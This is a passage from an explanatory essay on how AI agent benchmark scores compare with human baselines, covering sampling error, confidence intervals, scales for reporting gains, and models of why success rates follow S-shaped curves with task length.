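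A checking script can also reject correct work. In another OSWorld task, the agent has to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be set to noon, a requirement that isn't in the instruction.

Xie and colleagues observed that people often made careless errors in repetitive work such as copying and pasting, but Epoch AI points out that they never analyzed the causes of the human failures as a whole. Epoch AI judged about 10% of a later version of OSWorld to be seriously flawed. If the original had the same share of flawed tasks and the students failed every one, those tasks would account for about 37 of their 102 failures. The original probably had more flaws, but some faulty scripts are too lenient and pass bad work. Many of the failures were therefore probably the students' own mistakes.

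An agent that scores above 72% on OSWorld is more accurate on its tasks than those students, who had never used the programs. This is a much narrower claim than saying the agent is better than people at computer work. A bookkeeper who uses a spreadsheet every day might do far better than 62% on the spreadsheet tasks.

Even the narrower claim needs a qualification, because agents no longer take quite the same test as the humans did. Xie and colleagues still give 72.36% as the human score on the OSWorld project page, but the July 2025 overhaul changed most of the instructions and scripts. The students would probably do better on the repaired tasks, which could easily erase Agent S3's December 2025 lead of less than one task. WebArena has changed too. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) tests agents on WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited tasks and answers,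 while the 78% human score comes from the original.

### Timed professionals

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recruited people with more relevant experience. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of experience. They wanted to know how long each task takes a competent person, so they counted only successful attempts and averaged the times with a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts.

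These professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. Leaving out the failed attempts could make hard tasks look shorter than they are, if the people who would have needed the most time tended to give up.

The professionals knew their field but not the particular project. METR tested how much this matters by giving outside contractors problems that its staff had already solved in its own code. The contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the code's maintainers. An agent that completes a task that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore be doing work that would take a maintainer well under half an hour.

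### How the time allowed changes the verdict

A time limit could have lowered OSWorld's human score substantially. If the time groups above reflect the students' own times, they completed 90 of the 369 tasks within one minute and 210 within three. Unless they had worked faster, a one-minute limit would have cut their score to about 24%, and a three-minute limit to about 57%.

METR measured this effect directly in *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster, and scores the quality of the result instead of marking it pass or fail. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. They let agents divide their time among several attempts and keep the best result.

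| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | the experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | the experts scored twice as high |

The agents made progress quickly but gained less from extra time than experts did. They date from 2024, so the amount of time experts need to overtake the best agents has probably changed since. But whether the same agents beat experts on the same tasks depended on the time allowed, so a claim about human level on work like this means little without the time limit.

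### Four meanings of "human level"

Most benchmarks compare agents with the average participant, so the result depends on who takes part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. OSWorld's 72% comes from computer science students, who are probably better with computers than that sample would be, so it may be too high for the average adult. It may also be too low for an experienced user.

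"Human level" can also refer to the best expert, which is a much higher standard. In *RE-Bench*, 24% of the experts' attempts matched or beat METR's strong reference solutions. An agent could do better than the typical expert there and still be far behind the best ones. On OSWorld, the best expert would know all the programs well and check each result, and most of the remaining failures might come from faulty tasks.

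Another possible standard counts a task as solved if most members of a group succeed on it. If each person independently had a 72.36% chance of solving each OSWorld task, most members of a group of three would succeed on about 81% of the tasks, and most members of a group of five on about 87%. GPT-5.4, at 75%, would then score above one person but below a group of three, and Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, would score above a group of three but just below a group of five.

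The calculation works only if people fail on different tasks. If everyone fails on the same ones, because an instruction is misleading or a script is wrong, the majority does no better than one person. The majority standard therefore corrects for individual slips but not for faults in the benchmark. Estimating this standard properly would require several people to attempt each task.

The Remote Labor Index instead uses a professional's finished work as the standard. This is closer to what a client cares about than a student's score on short tasks, but it doesn't show how often a second freelancer would pass. Two competent designers can produce different work from the same brief, and evaluators might often prefer the original. If other professionals would pass 70% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2's 41% would be more than half the human rate, which is closer than a comparison with 100% suggests.

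A standard of this kind also depends on the people who judge the work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed language-research papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged AI-written text. The papers often left out important details, such as how the researchers recruited the judges, what instructions they gave them, and how far the judges agreed. The review counted even a brief mention of a detail as reporting it, so the real gaps are probably larger. Mazeika and colleagues did report how far their evaluators agreed, but only for the period when agents failed nearly every project.

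## Statistics: what a gain of a few percentage points means

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the many tasks its designers could have written, so an agent would score somewhat differently on another set of the same kind and size. The standard error measures how much. For tasks scored pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks:

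- standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on OSWorld's 361 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 361), or about 2.4 percentage points. Scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the agent's true success rate about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 75%.

The gap between two agents' scores includes the sampling error of both. If each agent took a separate set of 361 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.4² + 2.4²), or 3.4 points. Two equally good agents would then score at least two points apart more than half the time.

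The human score has a standard error too. The students succeeded on 267 of 369 OSWorld tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points, so an agent needs a lead of about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The first four agents to pass the students all scored 75% or less. The first agent on Yutori's list with a lead that large is Holo3, a specialized model from H Company, which scored 80.4% in April 2026, four months after Agent S3 first passed the human score.

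Some testers now publish margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2 on this software engineering benchmark. The next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of a little over six points each. Fable 5's lead is well beyond chance, but the other four are too close to rank reliably. The number after "±" can mean different things. The software company Vellum gives errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, but these are single standard errors, so the 95% margins are about twice as wide.

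### Scores near zero or 100%

The simple formula is inaccurate for success rates near 0% or 100%. At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 2 of 240 projects, for which the formula gives an interval from −0.3% to 2.0%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist for authors with a warning against symmetric error bars that produce impossible values like this negative rate.

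The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It includes every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval runs from 0.2% to 3.0%.

These calculations depend on the number of projects, which is unclear from the benchmark's documents. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the leaderboard uses only the 230 private projects and leaves out the 10 public ones. But the scores on the page fit a total of 240. A score of 2.50%, for example, equals six successes out of 240, and no whole number of successes out of 230 gives that figure. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3%, which Anthropic reported, fits either 99 of 240 or 95 of 230.

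Scale Labs also says that there is no confidence interval for the automation rate, but the counts are enough to calculate one:

| Agent | Successes out of 240 | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3.0% |
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
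| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The success rates at launch barely support a ranking. Even the gap between first-place Manus and last-place Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 1.4 standard errors. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of agents' deliverables and say which was closer to acceptable, so that failed projects could count as evidence too. The resulting Elo ratings were 509 for Manus and 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time.

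A confidence interval doesn't account for errors in judging. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, far above the interval around the human evaluators' figure. Adding more projects would have narrowed the interval around the AI judge's figure without correcting its errors.

Very high success rates are just as hard to measure. METR estimates, in January 2026 notes on the limits of its methods, that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, or the faults would hide the difference between a 98% agent and a 99% one.

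### Two models on the same tasks

Models tested on the same benchmark usually attempt the same tasks, which makes comparisons more precise. If the tasks happen to be unusually hard, both scores drop, and much of that drop cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, a gap of about nine tasks. The gap comes only from tasks that one model passed and the other failed, and the overall scores don't show how many of those there were. Perhaps Fable 5 alone passed 10 tasks and Opus 5 alone passed one. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 85. The split could also have been 40 to 31, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about one time in three.

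Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual tasks. The same result follows from the two models' standard errors and the correlation r between their task scores:

- paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Without pairing, the standard error of Fable 5's 2.6-point lead is 2.7 points. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 1.9, still too large to rule out chance. The correlation would have to be above about 0.75 for the lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

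The same reasoning gives the number of tasks a benchmark needs. Miller works through an example in which 969 independent questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Correcting an arithmetic error in the example (under its stated assumptions, the variance should be 1/12, not 1/9) lowers the number to about 730. The example also assumes that a model's score on a question doesn't vary between attempts. For two agents that score about 85%, each run once on pass-or-fail tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the benchmark would need about 1,100 tasks. With OSWorld's 361 tasks, the smallest difference that testers would have an 80% chance of detecting is a little over five points.

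### Repeated runs and related tasks

Running an agent several times reduces the error from its own randomness but not the error from the choice of tasks. If an agent always solves the same half of a benchmark, running it again adds no information.

Averaging repeated runs makes a real agent's score somewhat more precise. On Yutori's list, Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points for one run, which covers both the choice of tasks and the agent's randomness. Because the squares of the two errors add up, the agent's randomness accounts for about a third of the squared total (1.5² out of 2.5²). Averaging ten runs shrinks only that third, so the standard error falls only from 2.5 points to about 2.1.

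Most other entries on the list come from one run and show a standard deviation of 0.0, which means nobody measured the variation. If they vary as much as Agent S3, two runs of the same agent on the same tasks would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A developer who ran an agent five times and published the best result would gain about 1.7 points on average from luck alone.

Testers can also make a score look too precise by counting every run as a new task. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. Treating these as 63 separate tasks gives a standard error of 3.4 points. But there were only 21 tasks, each run three times, and the model failed one task all three times. Calculating the standard error from each task's average gives 5.1 to 5.6 points,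 depending on whether the other two failures were on the same task.

Related tasks have a similar effect. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. WebArena's tasks share templates, so an agent that can handle one version of a template can probably handle others. If every template had five versions and agents always passed all five or none, 800 tasks would provide only as much information as 160.

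### Four scales for the same gain

Even a gain that is clearly real can look large or small depending on whether it is expressed as a difference in percentage points, a ratio of success rates, a ratio of failure rates, or a ratio of odds. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4.

| | 2% to 4% | 96% to 98% | Remote Labor Index, 2.5% to 41.3% |
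|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +2 | +2 | +38.8 |
| Success rate | doubles | rises by 2% | rises 16.5-fold |
| Failure rate | falls by 2% | halves | falls by 40% |
| Odds | rise 2.04-fold | rise 2.04-fold | rise 27-fold |

Raising a success rate from 2% to 4% doubles the number of successes and hardly changes the number of failures, while raising it from 96% to 98% halves the failures and hardly changes the successes. The odds, which are successes divided by failures, roughly double in both cases. On the Remote Labor Index, successes rose 16.5-fold, from 6 to 99, and failures fell 1.66-fold, from 234 to 141, so the odds rose 27-fold (16.5 × 1.66).

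Developers can report a gain on whichever scale sounds best. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a web-browsing model with its predecessor on 300 tasks and describes the rise in success rate from 34.1% to 63.4% both as 29.3 points and as nearly double. The same rise is also a 44% fall in the failure rate and a 3.3-fold increase in the odds of success.

A ratio is very uncertain when the starting score rests on a handful of successes. Treating the Remote Labor Index's first and latest scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 12-fold to 64-fold for the rise in odds, and of 32 to 45 percentage points for the rise in the score. One more success for Manus at launch would have cut the rise in odds from 27-fold to about 23-fold.

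The choice of scale also affects how much progress seems to be accelerating. The best score on the index rose by 13.3 points in the nine months to July 2026 and by another 25.4 in the next four, which is more than four times as many points per month. But the odds rose 7.3-fold in the first period and 3.7-fold in the second, so they doubled only about one and a half times as often in the second period.

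### The share of the human gap closed

Another common way to describe progress is to give the share of the gap between an earlier score and the human score that an agent has closed:

- share closed = (new score − old score) / (human score − old score)

On OSWorld, GPT-4 scored 12.2% and the students scored 72.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 84% of that gap by scoring 62.9%. The share of the gap closed is easy to understand while agents are well below people, but it becomes confusing once they pass them. Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, has closed 123% of the gap, which is possible because the students' score is not the maximum. An agent that closed exactly 100% would still fail more than a quarter of the tasks.

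The measure can also exaggerate small gains. Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.2 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 and closed 97% of the remaining gap, but the failure rate fell by only a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.9%.

The share of the gap closed also depends on who took the human test. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent closed 68% of the gap to the human score on WebArena if that score is Zhou and colleagues' 78%, but 59% if it is Xie and colleagues' 88%. When the human score is 100%, the share closed equals the percentage by which the failure rate has fallen.

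### Which scale to use

Percentage points are usually the best unit for comparing two models on one benchmark, because each point stands for a fixed number of tasks and the paired standard error applies directly. Raw counts should accompany them when scores are close to zero or 100%.

The ratio of success rates is useful when failed attempts are easy to discard. Awadallah and colleagues use an agent to produce demonstrations for training smaller models, and they keep only those that pass their checks. A better agent raised the success rate on a set of web tasks from 67% to 83%. If the checks are accurate and an attempt costs the same with either agent, the better one produces 24% more usable demonstrations for the same money.

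The failure rate matters more when people have to check and repair the work. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, a person spends five minutes checking each one, and redoing a failure takes an hour. Raising the success rate from 96% to 98% cuts repair time from 40 hours to 20. But checking still takes 83 hours, so the total falls by only 16%. The actual saving may be smaller, because METR expects the remaining failures of better agents to be more complex and take more human work to fix.

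Odds help in deciding whether to trust an agent with unchecked work. The agent breaks even when its odds of success equal the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success. At a 96% success rate, the odds are 24 to 1, so the agent is worth using if the loss from a failure is less than 24 times the gain from a success. At 98%, the limit is 49 times. This is one reason why, as METR points out, some tasks aren't worth automating until the success rate is 98% or higher.

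Odds are also the safest of the four for extrapolating, because they can keep growing without the success rate ever passing 100%. On the Remote Labor Index, successes rose 2.6-fold between July and November 2026, and repeating that rise once would give an impossible score of 107%. Repeating the rise in percentage points would take the score past 100% on the third repetition, while repeating the rise in odds would give 72%, then 91%, then 97%. None of these is a good forecast, since the July and November tests may have used different scaffolds and budgets. Steady growth in the odds produces a plausible S-shaped curve, but that alone is no reason to expect agents to follow it.

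## Theory: why success rates might follow an S-shaped curve

Success rates can't rise above 100%, so they must eventually level off as agents improve. It is less obvious why they would rise slowly at first and then quickly. Long tasks could produce this pattern because small chances of error compound over many steps. A mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce it, even if the agent never made random mistakes.

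### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task takes n steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and its chance of finishing the task is

- success rate = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
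| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

On 50-step tasks, raising step accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, from 95% to 99.5%, takes the score from 8% to 78%. For comparison, the human baseline on OSWorld is 72%.

Success rates follow an S-shaped curve when the error rate per step falls by the same proportion with each model generation. If the error rate starts at 8% and halves each generation, success rates on 50-step tasks go from 1.5% to 13%, 36%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The gains grow from 11 points to 23 and 24, then shrink to 17 and 10.

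Under this formula, raising the success rate on OSWorld from 12% to the human score requires cutting the error rate per step roughly sixfold, almost regardless of how many steps the tasks take. Agents reached the human score in 20 to 24 months, so halving the error rate every eight or nine months would have been enough. Better scaffolds and repaired tasks also contributed to the rise, so the AI models themselves may have improved more slowly.

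### Sudden jumps from smooth progress

The same arithmetic underlies an argument about "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. A model may get steadily better at predicting each token (a word, part of a word or a few digits). But if an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, the score rises roughly as the per-token accuracy to the power L.

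Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in accuracy depend on how answers are scored. They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers was near zero for the smaller models and jumped for larger ones. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

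Agentic benchmarks that count only finished tasks have the same property. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so an agent with a true success rate of 0.1% would most likely score zero, and an improvement to 0.2% would probably go unnoticed. On OSWorld 2.0, finished tasks rose faster than partial credit, as one would expect if finishing a task depends on many parts going right.

But some jumps remain even with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the training loss (the model's error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. This happened with ordinary accuracy and with two continuous scores, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models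 trained to do addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where a jump remains after the score is changed, such as modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

The survey also criticizes how researchers detect jumps in BIG-Bench scores. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models fall below the threshold for emergence under the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

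These experiments are about single answers, not agents, but they show that we can't assume the underlying ability improves smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the debate also depends partly on what it means to master a task. For example, a program that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right hasn't added the numbers correctly.

A jump in scores can be hard to predict even when progress is smooth. A forecaster who measured step accuracy as 98% when it was really 99% would expect a score of 36% on 50-step tasks, but the actual score would be 61%.

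### Small gains and longer tasks

Turning the formula around gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set pᴴ = s and solve for the length H:

- H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.5% step accuracy it can manage 138 steps, and at 99.9% about 693, but going from 80% to 81% adds only about a fifth of a step. Each doubling of the feasible length therefore takes a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last. Going from 1 step to 2 takes 21 percentage points, while going from 32 to 64 takes about one. Scores on a benchmark of short questions could therefore rise more and more slowly while the length of feasible tasks was still growing exponentially.

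Sinha and colleagues tested whether AI models fail at long tasks because they make mistakes in carrying out the steps, so they removed the need for planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of these had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models got through more turns, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

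The formula assumes that agents never correct a mistake and that step accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment accuracy fell as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues also say their task leaves out much of what happens in real work, where a different plan can change the number of steps and how hard each one is.

The formula also doesn't predict how hard it will be to improve step accuracy further. Raising it by half a point, from 99% to 99.5%, means eliminating half of the remaining errors. That could be as hard as going from 90% to 95%, or harder if the easier errors were fixed first.

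### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord replaced steps with time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something fails, calls this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays. With T50 as the agent's 50% time horizon and t as the length of the task in human time:

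- success rate = ½^(t / T50)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. An agent that can do a day's work may therefore be unable to do two days' work, because if it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

The model also makes a prediction that METR's estimates can test. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives

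- T80 = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × T50

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent.

| | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | almost 4 h | about 70 min | 10 |

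Ord had only the first of these results in 2025 and reasonably judged that it was within the margin of error. The published version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives ratios of four to six across its models, higher than the predicted three. The figures for Opus 4.5 (from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*) and Opus 4.6 are much further from that prediction.

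These horizons are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Even at the bottom of that range, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 97 minutes, still above the estimated 70 minutes. But the 80% estimate has its own margin of error and isn't a separate measurement. METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve with too few parameters to match its two ends independently, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower an agent's estimated 80% horizon.

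The pattern across many AI models is harder to explain as noise. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard rate after a new analysis of METR's data. It used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which adds a shape parameter k:

- success rate = ½^((t / T50)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the success rate falls faster than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly near 0.6. At 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 6.6 times the 80% horizon. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, k was about 0.37, so their success rate fell even more gradually.

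### Why the curve is flatter than predicted

Ord took the low values of k to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. But tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which alone can flatten the curve, as he had noted in a footnote to the original paper.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 60% of tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and the other 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard rate is constant within each task. The agent's 80% horizon is 28 minutes, because it starts failing hard tasks even when they are short. Its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, because at that length it succeeds almost only on easy tasks. These horizons are almost exactly METR's figures for Opus 4.5.

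*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. For the kind of curve that METR fits, an 80% horizon less than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which. The estimates are therefore evidence against a single half-life for all of an agent's tasks, but not against a constant hazard rate within each task.

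Estimates of how much tasks vary in difficulty differ widely. A February 2026 analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task its own difficulty. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and under one minute for a randomly chosen task. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR agreed that the randomly chosen task is the right standard, but his own similar statistical model put recent 80% horizons at about twice METR's figures. He suspected that the analysis had counted errors in the task lengths as differences in difficulty, since nobody had timed a person on some of the tasks. Such errors can also flatten the curve, because they group together tasks whose true lengths differ.

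The human curve also has more than one possible explanation. People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours. If their success rate had kept halving every 1.5 hours, it would have been about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that averaging over people of different skill would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

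### When errors aren't independent

Agents often notice a failed command or a wrong click and try again. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but repairs half of those errors in time, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate on 50-step tasks is 61% instead of 36%. The formula still works if p means the chance of getting past a step without lasting damage. An agent can therefore improve by repairing more of its errors, even if it makes as many as before.

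Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues edited the history of their running-total task to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. This happened even with the largest models when they answered directly. Accuracy didn't fall this way in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In several smaller models, accuracy was also somewhat lower at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat.

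If the first mistake already ruins a task, any mistakes it leads to don't affect the success rate. The success rate then depends on the chance of getting each step right when all earlier steps were right. Average accuracy over all steps understates this chance when one mistake makes others more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested older models on simple tasks and found that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Yet pⁿ, which assumes the same accuracy p at each of n steps, fit success rates best of three curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Both findings can be true if most of the decline comes after the first mistake.

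Chains of errors do more harm when mistakes are repairable, because an agent that has started to go wrong is less likely to recover. They also concentrate failures in fewer runs, so if two agents make the same number of errors, the one whose errors bunch together will finish more tasks. This may be why the checkpoints that Claude Opus 4.8 passed on OSWorld 2.0 were concentrated in certain tasks, or some tasks may have been much easier for it.

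### Passing tasks in order of difficulty

Differences in task difficulty can produce an S-curve even without random errors. Suppose each task has a difficulty d, each agent has an ability a, and an agent always succeeds when a is greater than d and always fails otherwise. An agent's score is then the share of tasks with a difficulty below a.

If most tasks are of medium difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard, the score rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly at the end. For example, if difficulty follows a bell curve, raising ability in equal steps from two standard deviations below the average difficulty to two above gives scores of 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%.

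Researchers who design exams use a softer version called item response theory, in which success becomes gradually more likely as ability rises relative to difficulty:

- ln(odds of success) = a − d

If all the tasks are equally difficult, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so steady growth in ability makes the odds grow at a constant percentage rate. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the success rate rises more gradually. If they fall into an easy group and a hard group, the success rate can rise as agents master the easy tasks, stall, and rise again as they begin to solve the hard ones, even though ability grows steadily.

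The difficulty of METR's software tasks is unevenly spread in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks. Difficulty generally rose with the time people needed, but it barely rose across tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

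### Telling the explanations apart

A rising score alone can't show whether step errors are falling or agents are passing harder tasks, because both produce an S-curve. Tests on individual tasks can:

| Test | If random step errors cause failure | If task difficulty causes failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same task | some runs succeed and others fail | every run has the same result |
| Double its length with more of the same work | the success rate is squared | the result doesn't change |
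| Find where failed runs go wrong | in different places | at the same obstacle |
| Try a better agent | success becomes more frequent on most tasks | some tasks go from never solved to always solved |

METR's repeated runs show that difficulty plays a large role. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a single half-life applied to all these tasks, GPT-5's chance of success on each would have been between 40% and 63%. Over METR's usual six runs, only 3% to 7% of the tasks should then have had the same result every time, instead of about two thirds.

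Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. If success depended only on the AI model and the length of the task, the runs would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, but this happened in 83%. Random errors still matter, since a third of GPT-5's tasks in that range had mixed results, and GPT-4o's results on τ-bench also fell between the two extremes.

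Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard rate stays constant during a task, which Ord's curves left open. If it does, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. The 50% horizon for succeeding twice in a row should therefore be half the ordinary one. It should be less than half if the hazard rate falls during a task, and more than half if it rises.

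Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear case of a falling hazard rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the horizon for two successes was clearly more than half the ordinary horizon, which suggests a rising rate. The newer release gave a similar result overall, but when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the result did not hold for any of its ten strongest models.

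Even a clear result could mean that a two-hour task is more than twice as demanding for agents as a one-hour task, rather than that agents are more likely to fail late in a task. The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

### From ability to dates

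The pⁿ formula gives the score from step accuracy, and the difficulty account gives it from ability. None of these formulas includes time, so how fast scores rise depends on how fast step accuracy or ability improves. If step errors halve every six months, agents move through the S-curve twice as fast as if they halve every year. If progress comes in bursts, a graph of scores by date may have plateaus and jumps even when the underlying curve is smooth.

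Ord had to take the rate of improvement from METR's trend, in which the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. Combined with the half-life model, this implied that agents would reach 80% success on tasks of any given length about a year after reaching 50%. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 put the 50% horizon at ten times the 80% horizon, which at the same doubling time gives a delay of almost two years.

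Nguyen and Fithian likewise don't use release dates in their estimates, so they observe the exponential growth in time horizons rather than derive it from their theory. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, and all of them fitted the existing results about equally well. Agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks around September 2028 with steady growth and around November 2027 with accelerating growth. With growth that levels off, they would almost never get there.

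## Controlled experiments: repeated attempts, longer tasks and more time

Several research groups have changed one condition at a time to test whether an agent succeeds again on the same task, and how it performs with a longer task or more time. Most published benchmark scores don't measure this.

### The Princeton reliability study

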